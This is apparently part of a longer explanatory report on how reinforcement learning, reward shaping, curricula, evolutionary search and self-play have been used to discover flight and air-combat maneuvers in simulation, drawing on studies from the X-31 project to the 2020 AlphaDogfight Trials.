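The worked example gave each option three tries, but a learner that always took the option with the highest estimate would not try them equally. If it turned first, its estimate would be 0.5 for turning and 0 for climbing, so it would keep turning forever. It would never receive the reward of 3 for the diving turn, because a learner can only use rewards to rank the sequences it has tried.

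Q-learning with a table is mathematically guaranteed to reach the correct value estimates only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. This is impossible in a flight simulator with continuous controls.

Random selection becomes impractical for finding long sequences. If a reward depends on ten particular choices in a row from a list of eight maneuvers, random selection will find it about once in a billion attempts. An entropy bonus does little to help because it only varies individual decisions.

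Many researchers therefore reduce the number of choices. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a method for teams of simulated aircraft, uses 12 high-level commands, and *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) uses 10. The other common remedies keep the choices but help the learner by rewarding intermediate steps or starting it on easier tasks.

### Shaping the reward

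Suppose a designer wants the learner in the example to discover the climb sooner, and adds a bonus of 2 for every climb. If the aircraft can keep climbing, the best policy is now to climb forever, because that earns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, while climbing once and then diving earns only 4.7.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a designer can add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Suppose the potential is 2 when the aircraft is high and 0 at the start and the end. The reward is then 1.8 for the climb, −0.2 for each further step at height, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the diving turn. Climbing and then diving is still worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7, and climbing forever is worth nothing. The paper also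 proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The shaped learner is much quicker. After trying each option once, it estimates climbing at 0.9 and turning at 0.5, so it already favors the climb. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates. The learner is quicker because the designer has given it part of the answer before the first flight. If the estimate for the diving turn starts at 2 instead of 0, the first climb again comes out at 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, with no added reward.

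That would hardly matter if training time were unlimited, but the proof covers only which policy is best, not which one a learner will find in the time available. A hint that speeds up the search in one direction can also keep the learner from searching in another.

For example, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained simulated racing drones individually with two kinds of reward. The "dense" reward gave points at every step for getting closer to the next gate. The "sparse" reward gave points for passing gates and completing laps, with small penalties for crashes and violent commands. The researchers placed the obstacles so that a drone had to fly away from the next gate before reaching it, and tested each policy in 50 three-lap runs on each track.

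| Track | Success with dense reward | Success with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex | 98% | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On the clear tracks, the dense reward produced faster flying, with an average figure-eight lap of 4.76 seconds against 5.29. With obstacles it failed completely, which Pasumarti and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the gate. A drone would recover the penalties by finishing the detour, but it would have to incur them first. Removing the hints allowed the drone to find the detour on one track but, as the last row shows, didn't help on the other.

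How much shaping helps also depends on how long training lasts. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared shaped rewards with a plain win-or-loss reward in an online strategy game, using four training runs of each. After 24 hours, the shaped players led by 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, enough to win about 63%, and the best unshaped run was rated higher than two of the four shaped ones. The final player trained for far longer on wins and losses alone and became better than any human. But a game of Generals.io takes much less computation to simulate than an F-16, so designers of flight controllers have more reason to use shaped rewards.

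One compromise is to fade the hints out, as in *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for robot arms that gives the shaping reward a large weight early in training and steadily reduces it. The paper reports that detailed rewards help while the policy mostly fails, but later draw it toward small local gains and away from finishing the task.

### Starting with easier tasks

A curriculum changes what the learner practices without changing the reward. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a typical curriculum for a small aircraft that must reach a distant, maneuvering target in wind and turbulence using only noisy camera estimates. The task was too hard to learn all at once, so the researchers split it into ten stages. In the first, the target is close and slow and doesn't accelerate, and the policy mainly learns to fly. The policy moves to the next stage once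 it succeeds in 75% of flights. The last stage has an impossible threshold of 101%, so training continues until the computing budget runs out.

A program can also build the curriculum by working backward from the goal. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-rotor drone to fly through a series of moving waypoints, each with a required tilt. The drone gets the main reward only when it passes a waypoint. Their program takes a state at a waypoint and runs random control inputs in reverse, in steps of a hundredth of a second, to find states the drone could have come from. Early training flights start from these nearby states. The program then uses the critic to select states of middling difficulty and works backward again from those. Some flights still start from older states or from the true starting line, so that new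 training doesn't erase what the policy learned before.

Han and colleagues compared this curriculum with the plain reward and a shaped reward on three courses that included loops, barrel rolls and half-rolls into a dive. The curriculum learned fastest and reached the highest score on all three. With the plain reward, the drone rarely passed a waypoint, so it had little to learn from. The shaped reward gave the drone credit for every reduction in position and tilt error, which tended to make it favor immediate gains and settle on worse solutions.

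The drone also beat a conventional trajectory planner in a test with fixed waypoints, averaging 12.3 seconds to the planner's 16.9, with a tilt error of 10.2 degrees compared with 23.4. Nobody had specified the path between the waypoints, so the policy could find a better one. But people had placed the waypoints and chosen the tilts. The backward method depends on that because it starts from the end of a maneuver, so it can't be used for a maneuver nobody has thought of.

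### When people specify the maneuver

In some work the reward describes the entire flight. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a simulator for Turkish Aerospace's Hurjet trainer that could demonstrate aerobatics to student pilots. They began with a reference flight for each maneuver, which either a test pilot flew in a simulator or the researchers built by hand. Each reference flight lists a target roll angle, heading, speed, and climb or dive angle for every moment.

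The reward measures how closely the aircraft follows these targets. Each of the four scaled errors *e* contributes 1/(1 + *e*), so a perfect match scores 1 and an error of 1 scores 0.5. The researchers gave the climb angle more weight for a loop and the roll angle more weight for a barrel roll, and they penalized abrupt control movements. SAC then learned to move the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle.

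The system learned the loop, the barrel roll and the Immelmann turn (a half-loop followed by a half-roll) on models of both the F-16 and the Hurjet. The researchers report similar learning on 27 other trajectories that pilots created. Test pilots helped evaluate the results, and Cilan and colleagues say that the policies can match a professional's flying. Policies trained on the hand-built references seemed less human than those trained on pilots' recordings because they flew more smoothly.

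Nobody programmed the control movements, but the maneuvers can't be new, because any departure from the reference lowers the reward. If the policy produced a better loop, training would correct it as an error.

The researchers also flew maneuvers back to back, such as two loops, and the second was about as good as the first even though it started from wherever the first had ended. They suggest building complex flights from such maneuvers. This would amount to a library of learned maneuvers, though people still chose the order in these tests.

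### When people specify only what counts as a good position

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, the Brazilian paper that the first section cited for its recordings of a pilot, also describes an experiment without demonstrations. Two simulated F-16s face two others at long range. In one version, a learned policy controls only the leader of the first pair, and in the other it controls both aircraft. The opponents follow expert-written rules. The policy commands a heading and a speed, and holds each command for about five seconds.

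The friendly aircraft share one reward. For every pairing of a friendly aircraft with an opponent, the program compares how far each would have to turn to point at the other, and averages the results. A pair contributes the most when the friendly aircraft points straight at the opponent and the opponent points straight away. A second term rewards higher speed in such a position. In informal early tests, the researchers instead rewarded each aircraft for its own position, and the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation exposed.

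Air force pilots then watched recordings of the trained policies and recognized behavior from their own training, including mutual support, coordinated maneuvers and changes of target as the situation shifted. The researchers stress that they never told the aircraft to cooperate. The policy had no examples of cooperation to copy, but it rediscovered tactics the pilots already knew rather than inventing new ones. The reward also encouraged cooperation, because the researchers had designed it to capture what pilots call collective situational awareness.

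The same experiment supports the point about exploration. The researchers ran four learning algorithms on the same reward, five times each, for 500,000 steps. PPO reached the highest scores, SAC learned steadily but stopped lower, a third algorithm improved and then got worse, and a fourth made little progress. This isn't a fair ranking, because the algorithms differ in more than how they explore and the researchers left most settings at their defaults. But it does show that the reward alone doesn't determine how the aircraft flies. The setting was also limited to one altitude and to opponents that never adapted, so a policy could do well by learning their habits.

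Greco's *ACE*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, set out to see what "pure reinforcement learning", without expert-driven behavior, would produce in a simulated F-16 dogfight. The agent trained without demonstrations or a curriculum, using only a reward and practice against frozen copies of itself. The reward that worked best had ten parts, including rewards for closing the distance and for a good range and nose position, and penalties for flying too low, rolling too far or leaving the fight. Greco wrote no maneuvers, but this reward contains a fairly full description of how a fighter should fly.

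Even so, the results were modest. In a simpler task, the aircraft had to reach a fixed point in the air, again with a detailed reward. Over 100 test flights, a policy that received only the current readings succeeded 28% of the time, and two versions with access to recent history succeeded 44% of the time. In the dogfight, one of the two learning aircraft averaged 15 hits per engagement and the other 1.7, over only ten engagements. These scores compare the two learners with each other, so they are little evidence of how well either flew. The thesis doesn't compare the flights with human ones, so it doesn't show whether any of them was new to pilots.

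### How general the results are

Pierron and Lahire tabulate 22 studies of reinforcement learning for air combat and related flying tasks, published from 2019 to 2025, and all 22 used simulators. Half modeled no radar. Many gave both sides the same aircraft and an equal start, and many assumed perfect communication within a team. A tactic that works under these conditions may depend on them. For instance, a policy that always receives its opponent's position gains nothing in training from searching, or from avoiding places where it would lose sight of the other aircraft.

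Slow simulation also limits exploration. One group in the survey needed 18 to 21 days to train each type of agent, which makes it hard to repeat the training and check whether the same maneuvers reappear.

Only six of the 22 studies released their code, so outsiders can't easily check claims of novelty. The survey describes one method, ENACTIVE, that learns when to act as well as what to do. Its developers claim it covers a wider range of tactics than the basic fighter maneuvers, but its simulator is closed, so other researchers can't rerun the flights and compare them with what pilots already do.

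## How evolutionary search finds new maneuvers

Reinforcement learning usually improves one policy at a time, so what it finds depends on which actions that policy tries. Evolutionary search works on a population of controllers. A program flies each one in a simulator and gives it a fitness score. It then discards the worst controllers and makes new ones by combining and varying the better ones. Researchers were using this method to look for air combat maneuvers around 1990, and some now combine it with reinforcement learning.

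### Selection, crossover and mutation

The genetic algorithm is a form of evolutionary search modeled on breeding. It is easiest to follow with rules that pair a condition with a response. In this invented example, each rule is a string of five symbols. The first two give the condition, which is whether the opponent is behind and whether the aircraft's own speed is high. The other three give the response, which is whether to bank steeply, use a large angle of attack, and aim for a high speed. A 1 means yes, a 0 means no, and # means either is acceptable.

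| Rule | Opponent behind | Speed high | Steep bank | Large angle of attack | Aim for high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent B | 1 | # | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Child 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Child 2 | 1 | # | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Parent A is an ordinary fast turn. Parent B keeps the wings level, raises the nose and slows down. In crossover, the program cuts both strings at the same place, here after the third symbol, and swaps the ends. Child 1 banks steeply like A but slows down at a large angle of attack like B, which gives a slow, tight turn that neither parent produces. Child 2 speeds away in a straight line.

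Mutation changes a symbol at random. If it changes the second symbol of child 1 from 1 to #, the slow turn applies at any speed.

Selection, unlike crossover and mutation, favors good rules because it chooses parents according to fitness. If four rules score 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the program draws four parents with probability proportional to those scores, the best rule fills 1.6 of the four places on average and the worst fills 0.4. Selection only copies existing rules, so any new rule has to come from crossover or mutation.

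### What changes when whole flights are scored

In the earlier Q-learning example, the aircraft climbed and then made a diving turn worth 3, but the climb's estimated value was still zero after the first attempt. An evolutionary program can credit every rule used in a flight with the score of the whole flight, so the climb and the dive both receive 3 at once. This method is crude because a harmful rule also gets credit whenever the rest of the flight goes well. The program needs many flights with different combinations of rules to distinguish useful rules from those that just happened to be used in good flights.

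Evolution also needs no gradient. Policy-gradient methods make small changes to numerical weights, so they don't suit a list of rules or a flowchart, whose parts are either present or absent. Evolution can work on either because it needs only a score. Its drawback is that a random change to a million weights will rarely help, whereas a gradient gives a direction for changing all of them at once.

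A population of controllers can hold several solutions at once. One group might win with fast, wide turns while another wins with slow, tight ones, and a person can study both. But this variety tends to shrink because ordinary selection gradually fills the population with relatives of the highest-scoring controller.

### Maneuvers for an experimental fighter

The best-known use of this method in air combat was for the X-31, an experimental aircraft that could direct its engine exhaust to stay under control far beyond the angle at which its wing stalled. Pilots had little experience fighting this way. *Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes a long-running project to find tactics for the X-31 in simulated one-on-one combat.

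Their program was a learning classifier system, in which each member of the population is a single rule and the rules fly the aircraft together. At each decision, the program used a rule whose conditions matched the current situation. Each rule specified a bank angle, an angle of attack and a speed. If the aircraft could not achieve that combination at that moment, the simulator flew the nearest feasible one, so crossover could never produce a rule that the simulator had to reject.

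The opponent was a conventional fighter that reacted according to fixed rules. The program found maneuvers against it in which the X-31 made good use of flight beyond the stall, and test pilots judged the results favorably.

One of these was a variant of a known maneuver, the Herbst maneuver. The pilot raises the nose far past the stalling angle, which brakes the aircraft sharply, then swings it around while it is slow and lowers the nose to regain speed. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *April 29, 1993* records that an X-31 first flew the maneuver on that date, turning through 180 degrees with a radius of 475 feet, or about 145 meters. Turning that tightly at 200 meters per second would take a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, about 28 times gravity, far more than a pilot could survive. At 60 meters per second, it takes about 2.5 times gravity.

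The rediscovery is good evidence that the search worked, since it produced much the same answer as the people who had designed the aircraft for this kind of flight. It is weaker evidence that the maneuvers were new to human practice. They were new relative to the code, because no person had written the rules that produced them. Unusually, an engineer could still find the rule behind each command, as with a scripted controller.

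Learning classifier systems had often struggled with much simpler problems, so the developers asked why a fairly primitive one had succeeded here. They pointed to how it encoded actions and how it assigned credit, by giving rules the score of the whole engagement. But they thought the most important reason might be that their goal was to discover tactics, and the program never had to control a real aircraft while it learned.

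Genetic algorithms often disrupt their own best solutions, which makes them better suited to discovery than to control. Suppose the best engagement in four successive generations scores 60, 75, 40 and 90. The drop to 40 might happen because crossover has broken up a set of rules that worked well together. In a controller that learns during flight, that drop could mean a crash. For someone collecting tactics, it wastes a little computing time, and the engagement that scored 90 stays on record even if the next generation scores lower.

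The test pilots also objected that the opponent's strategy never changed. A maneuver that beats one fixed set of reactions may fail against a pilot who has seen it before. The comparison also favored the X-31 because the other aircraft could not fly beyond the stall, so its wins may have come as much from the aircraft as from the tactics. Smith and colleagues responded to the pilots by letting both aircraft learn, which made the results harder to judge.

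### Evolving whole plans and programs

The US Naval Research Laboratory had built a related system called SAMUEL a few years earlier. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) tested it on a simulated aircraft trying to evade a missile. The simulation was two-dimensional, and the system controlled only the aircraft's turning rate, which had nine settings. The six sensor readings could combine in over 25 million ways, so each useful rule had to cover many situations. An escape earned 1,000 points, and a failure earned ten points for each second the aircraft survived.

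In SAMUEL, each member of the population is a complete plan of up to 32 rules. Crossover swaps whole rules between two plans without changing the rules themselves. It is designed to keep together rules that fired one after another in a successful flight, so a child plan can inherit a working sequence. When the researchers turned off crossover but kept mutation, the plans were significantly worse throughout learning.

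Every plan started with random turns. When a random turn was part of a successful escape, the program added a more specific rule for making that turn in similar conditions. For example, if the missile had been 500 units away four seconds after detection, the new rule was to make the same turn when the missile was 300 to 1,000 units away and 2 to 11 seconds had passed. The rules were close to ordinary language, so a person could read them.

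The researchers also compared ways to divide 2,000 simulated flights per generation. With 20 plans flown 100 times each, scores rose quickly, then leveled off as the plans became alike. With 500 plans flown four times each, scores rose slowly at first but caught up with those from the middle option of 100 plans flown 20 times each. With the total number of flights fixed, a smaller population gives more reliable scores but fewer plans to combine.

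Schultz and Grefenstette later reported, in *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, that 50 generations raised the rate of successful evasion from 31% to 82%. In a simulated dogfight against an opponent that followed fixed rules, the success rate rose from 40% to 83%. But the 40% came from an aircraft that turned at random, so the opponent can't have been very good.

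Evolutionary search also had trouble with exploration. In another task, a simulated underwater vehicle had to cross a minefield, and random movement never succeeded. Every plan then scored badly, so selection had little basis for favoring one over another. The researchers had to supply a few handwritten rules, which succeeded 8% of the time by themselves. Starting from those rules, SAMUEL reached a 96% success rate.

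In his dissertation research, Frank Moore evolved evasive maneuvers with genetic programming, where the population consists of computer programs and crossover exchanges pieces of their code. Earlier solutions to pursuit problems prescribed particular maneuvers at exact distances, which requires knowing a lot about the pursuer. Moore wanted programs that would work when the pursuer's type and position were uncertain. He scored each program against pursuers from many starting positions, then tested the best one on a large set he hadn't used to evolve it. The separate test matters because a program can score well in training by fitting the particular cases used there.

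Moore's programs sent stick and throttle commands 50 times a second, and an encounter typically lasted 20 simulated seconds, so the computer had to run each program 1,000 times to score it on one case. Scoring a program on 50 cases would take 50,000 runs. A search often lasted several days on the computers he had.

Genetic methods have also produced opponents for experienced pilots. According to the trade publication Design Engineering, the company Psibernetix developed ALPHA, an air combat program, by combining a genetic algorithm with fuzzy logic, which uses rules whose conditions can be partly true. Early versions easily beat other AI opponents in simulation. Gene Lee, who contributed research to the project and flew against ALPHA, called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen.

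### Evolving networks

In neuroevolution, the members of the population are neural networks. A simple version varies only their weights. NEAT (Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies) also changes their structure, starting with small networks and adding units and connections over the generations. A new connection usually makes a network perform worse until its weights have adjusted. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, so that networks with new structures don't immediately have to compete with the whole population.

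*Imitation learning for modelling air combat behaviour* (Gorton, Asprusten and Bråthen, 2023) adapted NEAT to evolve behavior transition networks, which are flowcharts in which each action continues until the condition for moving to another action is true. The aim was to create a realistic opponent for pilot training, so fitness measured how closely a flowchart's flying resembled a demonstration, and a new tactic would have scored badly even if it was effective.

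The researchers had made the demonstrations themselves, using hand-built flowcharts to control simulated aircraft in two dimensions. Their method imitated these simple examples, but the search took up to 44 hours of computing to cover 92 days of simulated flight. That is about 50 hours of flight per hour of computing, even with many simulations running in parallel. The researchers blamed the military simulator, which became unreliable when they ran it fast, and recommended building a lightweight one for machine learning. Evolution needs many complete flights, so simulator speed often determines whether a search is practical.

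Evolved networks can also do well at low-level control. In 2010, Shepherd and Tumer evolved one to control a small four-rotor aircraft. The aircraft recovered even after a disturbance turned it upside down, while a well-tuned conventional controller could recover only from tilts of less than 60 degrees.

### Rewarding difference

All the searches described so far reward success, which can keep them from finding an indirect route. For example, the racing drones were rewarded for getting closer to the next gate, and this kept them from learning the detour around an obstacle. An evolutionary search that uses closeness as its fitness measure has the same weakness, because it discards the controllers that begin the detour.

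Lehman and Stanley's novelty search selects controllers by novelty score alone, using the nearest-neighbor measure from the first section. The slow, steep reversal in that section's example would become a parent because it is unusual, whether or not it helped the aircraft win. Once the program has recorded that maneuver, an identical flight scores lower, so selection favors flights that differ from it.

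Lehman and Stanley found that a search for novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to produce a robot that could reach the exit of a maze with many dead ends. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in three. A robot in a dead end near the exit had to move away from the exit before it could reach it, and only the search for novelty favored robots that did so.

A search that ignores success works in a maze because a maze has a limited number of places to go. An aircraft can fly badly in an enormous number of ways, so the same kind of search may spend most of its time recording different crashes. Well-chosen descriptors can limit this.

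### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, searches for controllers that perform well and behave differently from one another. The designer picks a few descriptors of behavior and divides each into ranges, which creates a grid of bins. The program repeatedly copies a random controller from the grid, mutates the copy and flies it. The copy goes into the bin that matches its behavior if that bin is empty, and otherwise replaces the controller there only if the copy is fitter.

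*Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) landing in windy conditions with MAP-Elites* (Adibi, Forer and colleagues, 2017) used this method to land a simulated 20-kilogram aircraft with a one-meter wingspan. The aircraft started 25 meters above the ground at 60 meters per second. A neural network with five hidden units set the thrust and the torque that pitched the nose. Each search began with 50 random networks and then made 1,000 mutations.

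Fitness depended on how shallow the path was in the last three seconds, with a very large penalty for not landing. The two descriptors were the aircraft's average distance along the ground and its average height during its last two seconds in the air. Distance ran from 200 to 900 meters and height from 0 to 4 meters, each split into ten ranges, for 100 bins.

Suppose a new network averages a distance of 430 meters and a height of 1.0 meter. It belongs in the bin for distances from 410 to 480 meters and heights from 0.8 to 1.2 meters. If the network already in that bin comes down at 4 degrees and the new one comes down at 2, the new one replaces it. A network that lands more steeply at 700 meters stays because it is in a different bin, and it may later mutate into one that is better than either of the other two.

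The first results lacked variety. Adibi and colleagues sum up the controllers as "pull up, at various rates". In a typical search without wind, seven controllers never landed and kept climbing until the simulation ended. The search kept them despite the penalty because it had found nothing better for their bins. Variety was low partly because distance and height tended to change together, which left many bins empty. The range of commands may also have contributed, since the paper lists torques from 0 to 5 newton meters, all in one direction.

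The researchers then gave each controller a second set of weights, which took over when the aircraft was descending and less than 5 meters above the ground. Human pilots raise the nose at a similar point, just before touchdown, to soften the landing. With this addition, the median number of different controllers in the grid doubled, and many of them leveled off near the ground. The researchers didn't program the leveling off, but they did decide that the controller's behavior should change at 5 meters.

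The experiment included 30 searches for each combination of wind or calm with one or two sets of weights. The wind speed varied around a wave that peaked at 15 meters per second, about 30 knots. The softest landings had a vertical speed below 1 meter per second and a path within 1 degree of level. In the sample searches shown, the version with wind and two sets of weights had the largest number of soft landings. Of 100 flights with random controls, 60 also reached the ground, so the hard part was landing gently.

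Random wind can also keep a poor controller in the grid, because one lucky score is enough to hold its bin. In one search with a single set of weights, a controller in the final grid came within 5 centimeters of the ground and then climbed without limit. It probably got its place from an earlier flight in more favorable wind. Flying each candidate several times would reduce this risk but require more simulation.

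The choice of descriptors mattered even more. When the researchers replaced distance with the aircraft's final pitch angle, only three controllers in the finished grid landed and the rest climbed away, even though each had two sets of weights. Descriptors averaged over a few seconds also worked better than values at a single instant, such as final kinetic energy, which a tiny change in the weights could alter greatly.

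The simulated aircraft could only move forward, move up and down, and pitch its nose, so the study didn't test crosswinds, which are a large part of what makes windy landings hard. The simulation also left out how airflow and wind change close to the ground. The study is better evidence that the method finds varied controllers than that any of them could land a real aircraft.

The grid keeps controllers that perform poorly, which is useful to someone looking for new maneuvers. Some controllers climbed, stalled and fell to the ground. They landed badly, but they flew in a distinct way that a person can inspect. Other researchers have used such grids to supply alternative behaviors for damaged robots.

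### Combining evolution with reinforcement learning

Hybrid methods use gradients for most of the learning and evolution for occasional larger changes. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* applies this to simulated engagements between two pairs of aircraft. Both aircraft in the learning pair share one policy network, so evolution varies only one set of weights. A version of PPO trains that network with gradients.

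After every 20 training engagements, the program makes five copies of the network and changes their weights, partly at random and partly in a direction that makes their actions less predictable. Each copy then flies ten engagements. If the best copy outscores the main network by more than 5 points, the main network moves part of the way toward it:

θ ← (1 − τ)θ + τθ*

Here θ is the main network's weights, θ* is the best copy's weights, and τ sets the size of the step. If τ is 0.1, a weight that is 0.50 in the main network and 0.70 in the copy becomes 0.52 in the main network. Moving only part of the way limits the damage if the copy scored best by luck, which is quite possible when the program picks the best of five copies after ten flights each. The program also saves the best copy's flights and gives them extra priority when choosing the main network's training examples.

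The complete system's win rate settled at about 90% after roughly 1,000 of 2,500 training engagements. Without the evolutionary update, the network learned noticeably more slowly at the start. A purely evolutionary method learned much more slowly than the hybrid, which is consistent with random changes being an inefficient way to train a large network. The researchers show these comparisons as learning curves and don't quantify how much evolution contributed to the final win rate. The 90% can't be attributed to evolution alone, because the complete system also used a changing set of opponents and the store of saved flights.

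The curves also count only the training engagements. Over 2,500 of these, evolution runs 125 times, and each time the five copies and the main network fly ten engagements apiece. That adds 7,500 engagements, or three for every training engagement. Ordinary PPO might have closed some of the gap if it had learned from as many engagements.

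## Training against opponents that also learn

The test pilots who reviewed the X-31's maneuvers complained that its opponent never changed its strategy. Once a learner can beat such an opponent, it has little left to learn. Each result helps show which actions were good when a policy wins half its flights, but when it wins 99 in 100, nearly every flight ends the same way and a better tactic can barely raise the score.

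A winning tactic doesn't work for long against an opponent that learns. The opponent's training favors whatever defeats that tactic, which gives the other side a new problem that nobody had to design. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) tested this in a simulated contest between attackers and defenders that did not involve aircraft. When the researchers stopped one side from adapting, the other side's strategies soon stopped developing.

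Self-play is the simplest way to keep a policy's opponent at roughly its own level, because the opponent is a current or recent copy of the policy.

### The Applied Physics Laboratory's loop

The Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the AlphaDogfight Trials trained its own learning agents in software it called the Coliseum. As DeMay and colleagues describe it, the Coliseum stores frozen copies of past agents, which no longer learn, and the newest agent trains by flying against them. The software usually picks more skilled opponents more often, though developers can change the odds. It periodically calculates the new agent's win ratio. When the ratio reaches a set figure, the software adds a frozen copy of the agent to the store, moves the curriculum one step closer to the full engagement, and continues training under the next version number.

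The number of test flights matters as much as the required win rate. Suppose an agent must win 60% of its flights but is only as good as its opponents, and no flight ends in a draw. It has a 38% chance of passing a ten-flight test by luck, but only about a 3% chance of passing a 100-flight test. With short tests, the store can fill up with agents no better than the ones before them.

To judge skill, the Coliseum uses the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised to rank chess players. Each agent has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. The usual formula for an agent's expected score is

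E = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the agent's own. An agent rated 1,600 that meets one rated 1,400 has a *d* of −200 and an expected score of 0.76, so it should win about 76% of the time. After each engagement the software adds K × (result − E) to the agent's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. If K is 32, the favorite gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. One result says little about skill, and DeMay and colleagues note that an accurate rating takes many games.

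### Cycles, forgetting and progress that isn't progress

Two learners can keep beating each other's latest strategy without either of them getting better overall. *Co-Evolving Complexity* describes an example in which attackers favored flanking, so the defenders had to learn to spread out. That gave the attackers a reason to switch to a tandem attack, which the defenders could counter only by concentrating. If concentrated defenders are easy to flank, the attackers can return to flanking and the cycle can repeat.

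Biologists call this kind of race the Red Queen effect, in which species must keep adapting just to hold their position against rivals that are also adapting. *Co-Evolving Complexity* treats constant change as desirable because it keeps the agents from settling on one brittle policy. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) says the pressure can maintain variety but can also trap both sides in cycles of temporary improvements that don't accumulate.

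Elo ratings can hide such a cycle. If policy B beats policy A 76% of the time, C beats B equally often, and A beats C equally often, a learner that moves from A to B to C and back to A beats its predecessor at every step. If the software rates each version only against the one before, the rating rises by 200 points each time. The second A would end up 600 points above the first, which implies that it should win 97% of their contests, although they are the same policy. Flying all three policies against one another would give them equal ratings, but those would wrongly imply that every contest is even. A single number per agent can't describe a cycle, so researchers often use a grid showing how every version does against every other.

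Forgetting is a related problem. A neural network uses the same weights for all its responses, and when opponents stop using a tactic, nothing in training preserves the network's response to it. A store of past agents is meant to prevent this by bringing old tactics back. It works less well if the software strongly favors skilled opponents, because it will then seldom select a weak early agent with an unusual tactic.

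### Two fighters that learn together

Smith and colleagues met these difficulties when they acted on the test pilots' complaint. They replaced the X-31's fixed opponent with a simulated F-18 that used the same kind of evolving rules, and let the two aircraft adapt to each other in runs of 300 engagements. They tried three schemes:

- With alternate freezing, one aircraft learns while the other's rules stay fixed, and then they change places.
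- Freezing with memory also takes turns, but rules from earlier rounds remain available.
- With parallel learning, both aircraft adapt throughout.

Alternate freezing makes scores the easiest to interpret. While the F-18's rules are fixed, a rising score for the X-31 means it is getting better against those rules. But each aircraft then trains against one strategy at a time, which makes the cycling and forgetting just described more likely. A memory makes forgetting less likely because an aircraft can reuse an earlier response when its opponent returns to an earlier strategy. With parallel learning, neither aircraft trains against a fixed target, but scores are the hardest to interpret. If the X-31 wins half its engagements both early in a run and at the end, the two aircraft may have improved greatly or not at all.

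Smith and colleagues report that both aircraft developed interesting strategies, but that the Red Queen effect, in which opponents keep adapting to each other, made the results hard to evaluate. One way to check whether the X-31 improved is to save copies during training and fly the late X-31 against the early F-18. If it wins far more than half of those engagements, it has improved, at least against that opponent.

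### Heron's league and the AlphaDogfight final

The best-known test of controllers trained against learning opponents came in August 2020, at the final event of the AlphaDogfight Trials. The top four of the eight teams competed in a knockout on the third and last day. Heron Systems beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in its semifinal and Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN by 16 to 4 in the final. It then beat an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5 to 0.

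Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report by Graham Warwick, describes how Heron trained its agent, Falco. Over about five weeks in total, Falco flew billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other agents with different rewards, ways of controlling the aircraft and network designs, not just earlier copies of itself. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said this variety made Falco robust against any opponent. Copies of one policy tend to share its habits, so a league like this should expose weaknesses that ordinary self-play would miss. Heron's victory fits that explanation but can't confirm it, since the teams differed in many other ways.

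One of those differences was how they aimed. The contest modeled each aircraft's gun as an imaginary cone, 3,000 feet long and 1 degree wide, extending from its nose, and an aircraft did damage by holding its opponent inside the cone. DeMay and colleagues say that accurate, aggressive forward gun attacks were key to Heron's success. Bell credited smooth control. Falco issued commands about 10 times a second, while many competitors seemed to issue 50, so it had to plan its path about three seconds ahead to keep an opponent in the cone. When Falco and PHANG-MAN flew nose to nose, both did damage, but PHANG-MAN's aim slipped off for fractions of a second, during which only Falco did damage.

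### What the training rules forbid

US Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet (about 150 meters) of each other or to take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, where 0 degrees is directly behind the target and 180 is head-on. The simulator enforced neither limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed DARPA's air combat program, told Aviation Week that both aircraft in the match against Banger, including the pilot's, routinely violated these limits.

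The limits exist to prevent collisions in training and would not apply in real combat. But Banger said training under them builds habits. He was uncomfortable flying where he might hit something or taking a high-angle shot, and the AI could exploit that. He also said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots for him in real combat.

So nobody had programmed Falco's head-on attacks, but pilots already knew them. Falco had practiced aiming over billions of training fights, and pilots weren't used to an opponent that attacked this way so accurately in fight after fight. When the commentators called its aim "superhuman", they were describing how well it flew a known attack.

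PHANG-MAN's head-on attacks are further evidence that the contest's rules encouraged this tactic. Two teams using different methods developed similar behavior in a simulator that allowed very close passes and awarded points for accurate aiming. The same learning algorithms might have produced different tactics in a contest that penalized close passes.

### How much five wins can show

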